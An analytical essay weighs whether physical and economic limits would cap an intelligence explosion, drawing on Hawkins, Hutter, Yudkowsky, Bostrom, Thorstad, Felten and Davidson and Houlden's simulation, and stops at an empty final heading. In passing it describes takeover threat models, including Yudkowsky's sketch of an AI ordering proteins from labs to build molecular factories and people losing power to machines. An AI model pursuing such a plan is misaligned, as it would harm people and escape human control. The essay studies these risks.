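In 2008 Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot and later turned to brain research, argued that limits on computers rule out a singularity. A computer that could design computers that are faster than itself might speed up progress for a while, he said, but computers can only get so big and so fast. It would never lead to infinitely fast computers, or even to computers faster than anything people could ever build. We would just reach the same limit a bit sooner. He added that exponential growth uses up exponentially growing amounts of matter, energy and time, which are always limited.

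Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered him in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online list of objections with short replies. He agreed that physics limits how intelligent anything can get, but said the limits "easily allow the intelligence required to transform the solar system".

The two men disagree less than they seem to. Hawkins shows that growth can't be infinite, and Muehlhauser grants it. But the "same place" where Hawkins thinks the world would end up could be extraordinarily far from where we are now, because he is comparing it with anything people could *ever* build. Perhaps people working alone would need ten thousand years to reach the best possible computers, and self-improving machines would need ten. Most people would call that an explosion, and it is consistent with Hawkins's argument.

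In his reply, Muehlhauser gives no argument for his claim about how high the limits are. Hutter supports the claim by observing that today's computers are very far from the physical limits. He thinks that if machines turned the whole planet into the best possible computer, the result would be a reasonable approximation to a true singularity. He also warns that engineering difficulties may stop the process well before then, and that the outcome might be less spectacular.

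Hawkins had another objection, about pace more than height. He thought intelligence comes largely from experience and training, which take time. Muehlhauser replied that a machine spread across the internet could learn from billions of copies at once and share what each one learned almost instantly. That would make up for a shortage of experience, but it wouldn't shorten an experiment that takes ten years.

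Encyclopedia articles on the intelligence explosion have concluded that if the limit is far above the human level, people could not distinguish the effects from those of a singularity with no limit. Muehlhauser had left this conclusion unstated. At least one copy garbles the ending, so that it compares two singularities that both have limits. People sometimes attribute the remark to Berglas because it directly follows a summary of his paper.

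The passage this summary draws on makes a different point. Berglas estimated that understanding speech takes up well over 0.01% of the brain's volume, and that an ordinary computer could already do it almost as well as a person. A computer 10,000 times as fast would then probably be at least as powerful as the whole brain. This is an estimate of the hardware needed to reach the human level and has no bearing on how far above that level the limit is. The remark makes much more sense as a reply to Hawkins, whose objection comes just before the summary of Berglas. Someone most likely inserted the summary between the objection and the reply. It is safer to treat the remark as anonymous and ask whether it is true.

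### What people would notice

In chess, the exact height of a ceiling far above human play hardly matters. Suppose someone plays one game a day for eighty years, about 29,000 games, and no game ends in a draw. Against a machine that is a thousand-to-one favourite, they can expect to win about 29 times. At a million to one, they will probably never win. At a billion to one, they would need about 34,000 lifetimes to expect a single win, and against a machine of unlimited strength they would never win. After a lifetime of losses, they could not tell whether they had been playing the billion-to-one machine or the unlimited one.

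The gap between a very large gain and an infinite one sometimes depends only on the units of measurement. Hutter imagines scoring chess programs on a scale where perfect play is 1. Programs might improve from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. If we replace each score I by 1/(1 − I), the same programs improve from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and perfect play scores infinity. Both scales rank the programs in the same order. A program that scores a billion on the new scale scores 0.999999999 on the old one, which is one billionth short of perfect play. Hutter thinks the original scale is more natural for chess. If ability in the real world also has a perfect score, an AI of "infinite" intelligence might do barely better than one that had stopped at a billion.

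Most of Hutter's paper is about who would notice an intelligence explosion. He contrasts outsiders, ordinary people who watch it, with insiders, software minds that take part in it. He first imagines that the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. For a while the outsiders could record events and play them back in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Then their recording equipment would fail to keep up, and they could measure only crude properties such as heat. Even a complete recording might not help, because data compressed as far as possible looks exactly like random noise. Hutter compares this to watching a black hole from a safe distance. Outsiders would see an interesting physical phenomenon, but he doubts they would still connect it with intelligence.

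If the insiders instead turn more and more matter into computers, the outsiders soon have to compete with them for resources. Hutter thinks the outsiders could probably only flee, and only for a while. In either case, they could not witness intelligence going to infinity.

The insiders might not notice much either. If extra computing power speeds up every mind and its surroundings equally, life feels the same to them, except that the outside world seems to slow down. If the power goes into adding minds, the society may get more inventive, but no individual gets cleverer. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable to both insiders and outsiders.

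This supports the claim that people couldn't tell a distant ceiling from none, but a difference they can't notice could still affect them. Hutter's fleeing outsiders lose everything even though they can't measure the machines' intelligence. The height of the ceiling doesn't matter only if their fate depends entirely on abilities that the machines acquire early.

History gives some support for this view. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human groups have repeatedly dominated others with fairly small advantages in science, technology and strategy, citing the Spanish conquistadors as an example. All these people had the same kind of brain, so the gap between them was tiny compared with the gap between a person and AI++. Smallpox and local allies account for much of the conquistadors' success, which weakens the example, but it still shows that a group can lose completely to opponents who are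 far below any ceiling.

The physicist David Deutsch has objected that AI is nothing special, because the world already contains billions of general intelligences. Muehlhauser answers in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* that software has advantages over a population of people, because it runs faster, copies itself and can give all the copies the same goal. These advantages don't require any mind to be better than a human one. If they are enough to put people at the mercy of machines, the level of intelligence needed to do so is close to the human level, and nearly any plausible ceiling is above it.

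### Whether growth would get that far

A high ceiling makes no difference if AI never gets near it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the key quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more work AI can do after it puts its work into building larger, faster or better-designed AI.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. He offers it as a simple example of feedback, not as evidence about AI. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. Because this number was above 1, the reaction kept growing, and it doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the other neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The generation time in the AI loop has the same effect as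 this delay, so two processes with identical returns can run at very different speeds.

In one of Yudkowsky's three cases, which he calls a fizzle, returns are well below the break-even point. The argument for it is that many computing problems take exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so an AI that invests w units of work in itself gains only log(w). With 1,000 units it gains 6.908, and reinvesting that gain raises the figure only to 6.915. In a fizzle, engineers might build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that millions of copies achieved little more than one.

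In a combustion, returns stay slightly above break-even, as they have in the world economy, so growth speeds up gradually and people have some chance to react. In an explosion, returns are far above break-even and come quickly, because the AI can rewrite its own software or get more computers without waiting for a new chip factory.

The argument that the ceiling's exact height hardly matters fails if growth stalls well below the ceiling. Sceptics who expect returns to fall fast, such as the philosopher David Thorstad, can therefore accept that the ceiling is very high and still reject the conclusion.

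Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue that an intelligence explosion would not fizzle out. If each step towards intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, evolution should have slowed dramatically. But *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor with a much smaller brain. He adds that people have invented agriculture, science and computers but could not use these to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make equivalent improvements to itself, so its growth should be steeper than ours has been.

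Berglas makes a similar argument from DNA. He estimates that the genetic differences that make people more intelligent than chimpanzees might come to as little as 0.01 megabytes, which is tiny for a piece of software. He reasons that if such a small change made such a large difference, going beyond the human level might not be much harder than reaching it.

Neither argument is strong. Yudkowsky calls his own comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and the time evolution took is a poor measure of how hard the problem was, because population sizes and the strength of selection varied. A small change can also be very hard to find, and evolution had millions of years to produce the one Berglas describes. More importantly, both arguments are decent evidence that returns didn't collapse on the way up to the human level, but the indifference argument depends on what happens above it.

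Yudkowsky also cites the progress of chess programs, which extends past the human level. Each equal gain in Elo rating has tended to require multiplying the computing power, the kind of diminishing returns that could make an intelligence explosion fizzle. Yet a chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, and programs are now far better than any person, so steeply diminishing returns don't have to stop progress near the human level. But people supplied the faster computers and better programs. Because chess programs don't design their successors, their record is much better evidence about the height of the ceiling than about the feedback loop of self-improvement.

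Bostrom reduces the whole problem to a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort put into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Once the AI does most of the design work, optimisation power rises with its ability. If recalcitrance then stays the same, s in the growth equation is 1. If recalcitrance rises as the square root of ability, s is 1/2, and if it rises in proportion to ability, s is 0. A ceiling is a level of ability at which recalcitrance becomes infinite.

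The indifference argument can hold even if returns are too low for an explosion. When s is 1/2, with the same starting point as in the earlier table, a billion-fold gain takes 63,000 years, but a hundred-fold gain takes only 18 years. A slower start would lengthen both times in proportion. Chalmers suggests that a hundred-fold gain might be enough for superintelligence. If it is also enough to decide what happens to people, the argument doesn't depend on reaching the larger gain.

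### Which outcomes level off

We can only guess how low that level is. Yudkowsky sketches an intelligence explosion in which an AI improves its own software, acquires more hardware, and becomes able to work out how proteins fold. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, uses the results to build molecular factories, and is soon making much faster processors. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments, but this did not lead to molecular factories. Yudkowsky gave protein folding only as an example, and predicting a protein's shape is a long way from building a factory out of proteins. Still, this is some evidence that overpowering people would take more ability than such sketches suggest, and the more ability it takes, the more it matters where growth stops.

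The chess example works because losing has a limit. Nobody can lose more than every game, or be more than completely at the mercy of a machine. The benefits of intelligence may have no such limit. Suppose the good that AI does for people rises by one unit with every ten-fold gain in its ability. Returns then diminish steeply, but a billion-fold gain is still worth three times as much as a thousand-fold gain, and an unlimited gain is worth an unlimited amount. The height of the ceiling therefore matters unless the benefits stop growing altogether or people stop wanting more of them.

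People also care about particular abilities more than about intelligence in general. Chalmers lists doing science, making weapons and being happy among them, and he warns that they may not rise in step with the ability to design better machines. A loose connection is enough for his argument, as long as a large enough gain in design ability always produces a given gain in the ability people care about. His example is a thousand-fold gain in design ability that produces a hundred-fold gain in the other ability. But the looser the connection, the more the ceiling matters. If a hundred-fold gain in medical research took a trillion-fold gain in design ability, an AI whose design ability stopped growing at a billion-fold would never achieve that medical gain.

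Small differences near the top could matter a great deal to the machines themselves. Hutter suggests that in a society of nearly perfect agents, a tiny advantage may decide which ones survive or hold power. In chess, a machine with billion-to-one odds of beating a person is a million-to-one favourite against a machine with thousand-to-one odds. A person who loses to both would barely notice the difference, but might care very much which was in charge if only one had any concern for people.

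Kurzweil's forecast is about people who have merged with AI. On Hutter's account, they would be insiders, competing with other minds that had gained as much as they had. Hutter doubts that they would remain human for long, because only the artificial part of such a mind could keep growing, and the biological part would eventually be superfluous. If they did remain human, they would have as much reason as any machine to care whether growth stopped at a billion-fold.

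## The view that returns fall too soon for an explosion

Many people who doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion argue that each improvement to AI will be harder to find than the last, so the self-improvement loop will slow down before it has made AI much more capable. They don't dispute that the ceiling could be very high.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the most detailed case for this view. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He rejects the claim that self-improving AI would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He sets quite a high threshold for an explosion. Growth of 2% a year would take almost 350 years to produce a thousand-fold gain, and he points out that even intelligence that doubled every two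 years would take twenty years. Many people would call a thousand-fold gain in twenty years an explosion, so some of what his opponents believe could be true even if his arguments succeed.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, where by "extraordinary" he means improbable before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose someone gives an explosion a 1% chance, then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if an explosion is coming as it would be otherwise. They should raise their estimate to only about 9%. A second, independent piece of equally strong evidence would bring them to about even odds.

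Thorstad thinks the claim is improbable because fast growth often slows down. A famous model from 1960 fitted world population growth very well and implied that the population would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Other comparisons make the claim look less strange. By Thorstad's own figures, the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, so growth through many orders of magnitude has happened in computing. Someone who compares an intelligence explosion to the growth of chips will start by thinking it much more probable than someone who compares it to the growth of populations. Appealing to the burden of proof is therefore a weak argument by itself. How heavy the burden is depends on how surprising an explosion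 would be, and people disagree about that largely because they disagree about Thorstad's other arguments.

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The first fish caught are near the surface and easily fooled, and the ones left are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. He adds that AIs doing research would face the same problem, however clever they were, because easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

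The best evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers, it divides research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The factor depends on whose spending is counted, and ranges from 8 on the narrowest measure for the whole industry to 26 on the broadest.

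They found much the same nearly everywhere they looked. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. In the mid-1980s, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. But research productivity for cancer rose for about a decade before it fell, and one of their two measures for cotton yields rose over the whole period.

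This is strong evidence that research gets harder, but an explosion depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than AI can add researchers. Bloom and colleagues also estimated β, the parameter in Jones's equation for how quickly ideas get harder to find. They set λ to 1, which makes the returns to research, r, equal to 1/β.

| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
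| Computer chips | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Firms' sales | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| US economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Corn yields | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Chips have by far the highest returns in the table. Research effort doubled a little over four times between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. Bloom and colleagues explain that research productivity in chips fell so fast because the number of researchers grew so fast, not because ideas were running out unusually quickly. Thorstad uses Moore's law as his main example of diminishing returns in computing. The returns did diminish, but they would have been more than enough for accelerating growth if better chips had supplied the extra researchers.

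A commenter in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a related complaint. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as at the start. The next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first, so the commenter was not surprised that it would take 25 times as many researchers. Measured by the density each researcher adds, research had become over a million times more productive.

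Research on AI software may not have the same returns as research on chip density. Returns can be as low as those for corn and soybeans. But AI could add researchers on a scale that no industry has managed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do all of the research, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers now.

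A jump like that can matter a great deal even when r is below 1. Suppose software efficiency doubles every year while people do the research, and AI then multiplies research labour by a thousand overnight. With the figures used earlier for a loop that slows down (λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, so r = 0.75), progress immediately becomes 63 times as fast. It then slows with every doubling, but a thousand-fold gain in efficiency still takes only about four months, and growth doesn't fall back to its old pace until efficiency has risen a billion-fold, about seven years after the jump.

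If ideas in AI ran out as quickly as they have in the US economy, the same thousand-fold jump would give only an 18-fold gain before progress returned to its old pace. Both calculations ignore bottlenecks and apply an equation far outside the conditions in which economists have tested it. Still, they suggest that how far returns are below 1 matters more than whether they are below 1.

### Bottlenecks and limited resources

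Thorstad also argues that one slow step can hold up the whole process. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work without limit and can't speed up the rest, the whole job gets only ten times faster. He doubts that AI could speed up every step at once. Better hardware needs mines, factories and a lot of electricity, and nobody should expect all of these to become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Software may have less room for improvement than people hope, since researchers have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time.

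A ten-fold speedup would still produce a decade of progress every year, and the limit would rise to a hundred-fold if AI later sped up nine-tenths of the tenth of the work that is still slow. Some bottlenecks seem likely to be automated in this way. When AI began writing most of Anthropic's code, human review became the slow step, but AI might do that too. Other bottlenecks are much harder to remove. For example, replacing the workers who build a chip factory doesn't make the concrete set any faster.

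Thorstad also argues from limited resources, again using chips as his example. Packing more transistors into the same area takes more power and produces more heat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He infers that any way of improving AI will eventually run into limits of this kind. He is surely right, but that could mean growth slows after a ten-fold gain or after a billion-fold one. The argument is also weaker against a software intelligence explosion, which doesn't need smaller transistors.

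The sceptics have a better argument against an explosion driven by software alone. In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and that experiments need computing power, which a software explosion by definition doesn't add. They accept that if researchers' effort were all that mattered, such an explosion would be about as likely as not. But they think this assumption is probably wrong, and that the explosion would stall once AI researchers ran short of chips to test their ideas on.

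How soon a software explosion stalled would depend on how easily extra thinking can replace missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of equipment limits output however much labour is added, while at 1 or above there is no such limit. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett borrow one from US manufacturing, where a study put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. With that figure, they say, a software explosion would stall after less than a tenfold improvement.

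Tom Davidson tried to reconstruct this claim in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He used a standard production formula:

speed of progress = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is computing power, L is research labour, and both start at 1. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With C fixed, multiplying labour by ten makes progress 2.4 times as fast, by a thousand 4.9 times, and by a million 5.6 times. Even an unlimited number of perfect researchers would make it less than six times as fast. Progress would then slow again as research became harder, as it ordinarily does.

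Erdil and Barnett give two more reasons. Of the kinds of software they had studied, AI had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, both about three- to four-fold a year, which suggests that experiments matter for progress. Researchers have also been automating parts of their work for decades, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and more recently AI coding tools, and this has sped up science only a little. They admit that all this evidence is of low quality and that AI research could be unusual.

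Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion would be unlike the settings that the economic estimates come from. In those settings the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also cover adding more workers, not making workers cleverer or faster. He also argues that the supply of experiments isn't fixed, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of AI ability.

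A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the biggest training runs, and their number doesn't grow. In support of this, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of computing to develop and test. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world had enough chips to run had fallen a great deal over the previous ten years, because the biggest runs had grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress hadn't slowed.

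Davidson, one of the main critics of the bottleneck argument, expects computing power to hold back an explosion only in its later stages. Yet even he gives just a 10–40% chance of an explosion, under a demanding definition that requires effective compute for training to rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

### Intelligence may rise more slowly than its inputs

Thorstad's remaining argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of computer chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, the computers of 2022 would have been 33 million times as intelligent as those of 1972. He thinks many people will find this implausible, and that anyone who believes it should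 explain what "intelligent" means.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, had turned the same pattern into an equation in January 2018, in a series of posts for CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Chess programs had gained Elo points at a steady rate for more than thirty years, although both the computers and the algorithms were improving exponentially. Suppose that designing machines is like chess, and that every ten-fold rise in a machine's intelligence, I, adds the same fixed amount to its skill as a designer. Its rate of improvement then rises only as the logarithm of its intelligence:

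dI/dt = k log(I)

After a long time T, intelligence is roughly proportional to T × log(T), which is barely faster than a straight line.

For example, suppose a machine starts with 10 units of intelligence and gains one unit a year. At 100 units it gains two a year, and at 1,000 units it gains three. After a century it has reached about 197 units. A machine that never sped up would be at 110, and one whose yearly gain grew in proportion to its intelligence would be at about 220,000.

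| Gain in intelligence | Constant speed | Speed rises as the logarithm | Speed rises in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold | 90 years | 55 years | 23 years |
| Hundred-fold | 990 years | 395 years | 46 years |
| Thousand-fold | 9,990 years | 2,900 years | 69 years |
| Billion-fold | 10 billion years | 1 billion years | 207 years |

Felten finds it very plausible that machine design has returns like these, though he says nobody can know for sure. He concludes that people who predict an explosion have to explain why machine design wouldn't have such returns.

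Several readers objected that Elo ratings are logarithmic, so the programs' odds of winning had grown exponentially. At 50 Elo points a year, Felten's figure for the historical rate, the odds double about every two and a half years. Felten answered in the next post, CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), that anyone can turn a straight line into an exponential, or the reverse, by changing the scale. He prefers Elo because chess officials chose it long before anyone argued about AI, and because they divide players into classes at evenly spaced Elo ratings.

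That is a good reason to use Elo for ranking chess players, but it has no bearing on self-improvement. Self-improvement depends on how much faster a better designer improves the next machine, and chess results don't measure this because chess programs don't design anything. If skill at design works like an Elo rating, the logarithm column in the table is the right one. If it works like the odds of winning, speed rises as a power of intelligence, and with a power of 1 the last column is right. The same chess results fit both, so Felten has described how self-improvement could fizzle out but has given little evidence that it would.

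Another reply to the sceptics doesn't depend on how anyone measures intelligence. Twice as much computing power can run twice as many copies of the same AI, so the amount of research labour can rise in proportion to hardware or software efficiency even if intelligence rises slowly or not at all. But a million copies of a mediocre researcher might never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would, so the strength of this reply depends on how much of AI research needs such ideas.

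### Thorstad's answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers had defended the proportionality thesis with the example of Turing. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

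Both criticisms are fair. They leave Chalmers with little evidence for the thesis, even over the limited number of rounds he needs, though they don't show that it is false.

Bostrom gave five reasons to expect that AI would stay easy to improve, or have low "recalcitrance" in his terms. Thorstad considers three plausible but too weak: engineers might quickly tidy up the first computer emulation of a human brain, feed an AI a much bigger library, or run it on better hardware. None of these would obviously keep working for long, and Thorstad notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, but "this knowledge has only taken us so far". The other two reasons are that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, and that AI might reach a level of general reasoning at which it can improve itself rapidly. Thorstad thinks these merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

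Thorstad's last objection is to Bostrom's arithmetic. Bostrom supposed that AI's capacity had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort. That would mean each unit of ability had become easier to add in proportion to the ability already reached, so once AI supplied the effort itself, the growth exponent s would be 2. In Bostrom's model, intelligence then grows a thousand-fold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad points out that the effort wasn't constant, since research on chips grew 18-fold, and that computing capacity isn't the same as intelligence.

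The first correction makes little difference. With the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for chips, s falls from 2 to 1.8, and growth is still singular. Thorstad takes their figures to show that recalcitrance has been rising, but the figures measure the effort needed for each *doubling*. Bostrom's ratio uses the effort needed for each added *unit*, which fell enormously.

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second correction, and specifically on how slowly intelligence rises. If a machine's ability to do research grew as the square root of its hardware, s would be 1.3 for the hardware, and growth would still accelerate. If that ability grew only as the logarithm of hardware, as in Felten's equation, growth would soon slow down. Thorstad has shown that Bostrom's evidence is inadequate, which was his stated aim, but an intelligence explosion could still happen even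 if intelligence grows more slowly than hardware.

### Slow growth or a ceiling near the human level

None of these sceptics claims that AI would hit a ceiling at about the human level, though people sometimes read their arguments that way. Felten's equation has no ceiling. Erdil and Barnett's bottleneck slows software improvement on a fixed stock of chips, so that each doubling takes longer than the last, but it doesn't limit how good the software can eventually get.

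Erdil and Barnett expect AI to eventually outperform people at nearly all economically valuable work. They think most of the gains will come from using AI throughout the economy, including to make more chips, and they call this a "general automation explosion". In their view, economic growth might become ten or more times faster than it is today. Many people would find such a world at least as disruptive as the one that believers in a software explosion describe.

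The only definite ceiling in this debate is in chess, where nobody can do better than perfect play. Machines have nearly reached that ceiling, which is well above the human level. Felten estimated how close programs were to it by imagining a player who makes one mistake in every two games. Against a perfect opponent, she would at least draw the games in which she made no mistake and so score at least 25%, which puts her no more than about 200 Elo points below perfection. From research on programs' actual error rates, he put perfect play at around 3,600 points and the best programs of 2018 at 3,400 to 3,500. No person has ever been rated above 2,900. Ratings of people and programs aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of 700 points would make a perfect player more than a fifty-to-one favourite against the best human in history.

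If the sceptics are right about the pace of growth, the height of the ceiling hardly matters for a long time. At Thorstad's example rate of 2% a year, a machine that matched an average person in 2030 would be about four times as intelligent by 2100, whether the ceiling was a hundred or a billion times the human level. Thorstad notes that slower growth would also give people longer to react to powerful AI and rival projects longer to catch up with the leader, so no single system could easily take control.

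## The view that an explosion would be large but bounded, and can be estimated

Some researchers have tried to calculate how big an intelligence explosion would be. The fullest attempt is Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They conclude that AI working on its own software would probably make more than three years of progress in one year, but probably not more than ten. This puts them between sceptics, who expect self-improvement to stall early, and people such as Yudkowsky, who think it could run its course in days. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers, but it is useful for showing which assumptions determine the size of the explosion.

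### The scenario

The simulation begins when AI can do all of an AI company's research. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. A company with 1,000 researchers would get 30,000 AIs and 900 times as much research labour as before.

From then on the company's stock of chips stays fixed, so all further progress comes from software. Nobody pauses the work to understand it, check that it is safe or take legal advice. Fixing the stock of chips makes the forecast too low, since in practice companies would keep buying more. Leaving out pauses makes it too high if people would insist on some. Davidson and Houlden also assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI by as much as it has in recent years.

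### The four inputs

The model needs four numbers, and since nobody knows any of them precisely, Davidson and Houlden give each a range.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research at the start (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel work (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

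The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once the AIs take over. It is far below 900, because the AIs have to share the same chips for their experiments and will often duplicate each other's work. Interviewers asked five AI researchers about such a workforce. The researchers' answers to a direct question implied that software progress would be about 10 times as fast, while their answers about each source of speed-up implied 28 times. A simple economic formula gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, 8, because weaker AI systems will probably have made many of the easy improvements already.

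The returns to research, r, determine whether progress then speeds up or slows down. To estimate r, Davidson and Houlden started from past efficiency gains in computer vision and made several adjustments, some up and some down. Their range includes both progress that quickly fizzles out and a violent explosion, and r starts above 1 in a little under 60% of it. They estimated the distance to the ceiling by comparing AI training with how efficiently people learn, then guessing how much better than people a machine could be.

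The last input, p, measures how much it helps to put more researchers to work at the same time. Doubling the research labour multiplies the speed of progress by 2^p, which is only 1.23 at the median value of p. This input does not affect whether progress accelerates, but it determines how sharply.

### How the simulation works

Davidson has pointed out that the model itself is only four lines of code. It repeats these steps:

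1. Software doubles.
2. The clock moves forward by the time that doubling took.
3. The model sets the length of the next doubling, which is 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last.
4. The model lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

If r is exactly 1, the exponent in the third step is zero and every doubling takes the same time. With p at 0.3, an r of 2 makes the next doubling about 10% shorter, and an r of 0.5 makes it 23% longer. As r approaches zero, 1/r grows without limit, so each doubling takes far longer than the one before and progress comes to a halt.

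Software "doubles" here when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. If AI becomes cleverer instead of cheaper to run, the model converts the improvement into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful.

### The median case

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled about every three months. With all four inputs at their medians, an eightfold speed-up would cut the first doubling to about 11 days.

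To calculate how quickly r falls, we need the distance to the ceiling in doublings. Software has been doubling four times a year, and Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. Software alone would therefore have to double eight times to match one year of overall progress, and 88 times to match 11 years.

A note in the paper counts each year of progress as four doublings, which would put the ceiling only 44 doublings away. But the note refers to effective compute, and the model treats each doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software. The published results also rule out the lower figure. At four doublings a year, even the most distant ceiling would allow only eight years of progress, so no run could have fitted ten years of progress into one.

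With 88 doublings to go, r falls by a little under 0.014 each time. The first doubling takes 11.4 days, the second 11.0 and the third 10.7. The rest of the run goes as follows:

| Doublings so far | Time since the start | r | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 days |
| 15 | 5 months | 1.00 | 9 days |
| 30 | 9 months | 0.79 | 12 days |
| 45 | 21 months | 0.59 | 50 days |
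| 60 | 14 years | 0.38 | 4 years |

Progress is fastest after about 15 doublings, when r falls below 1. If the ceiling were 44 doublings away, the peak would come after seven or eight. At the peak, software is improving about 11 times as fast as it did before the explosion, but only a third faster than just after the AIs took over. Five-sixths of the doublings between the start and the ceiling still remain.

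The first year brings about 35 doublings, or 4.4 years of progress at the recent overall rate. The second brings only about 11 more. After about two and a half years, software is improving no faster than it did when people were doing the research, and AI still has more than two-fifths of the way to go to the ceiling. The 66th doubling takes 25 years. The median explosion therefore ends because returns fall, long before AI gets close to the ceiling.

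The median run completes thirty doublings of software in less than ten months, which by one measure is a billion-fold improvement. The same thirty doublings raise the effective compute for training only about 33,000-fold, and they amount to less than four years of recent progress. A claim that AI software has improved a billion-fold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the unit.

### The results

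Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, each time drawing the four inputs at random from their ranges. This gave the following probabilities:

| Progress at the recent overall rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round these to about 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%. They think AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been, and might be more than ten times as fast. They don't expect it to be thirty times as fast unless AI finds a radically different approach, because the present approach would need about thirty orders of magnitude of further efficiency gains.

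Three years of progress would be a large jump. About three years separated GPT-2, which could barely keep to a subject, from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated that from o3, which could reason through hard mathematics problems. The simulation also starts with AI that can already do the work of expert researchers. Davidson and Houlden illustrate a larger explosion, of six years' progress, with an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. By his estimate, a company would go from 30,000 AIs as good as top experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million much more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

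The 57% includes some runs in which progress slows from the first day, because a large enough jump in research labour can make up for low returns for a while. For example, if r starts at 0.8, the initial speed-up is 32 (the largest value), and the other two inputs are at their medians, the first year still brings about three and a half years of progress.

### What a higher ceiling changes

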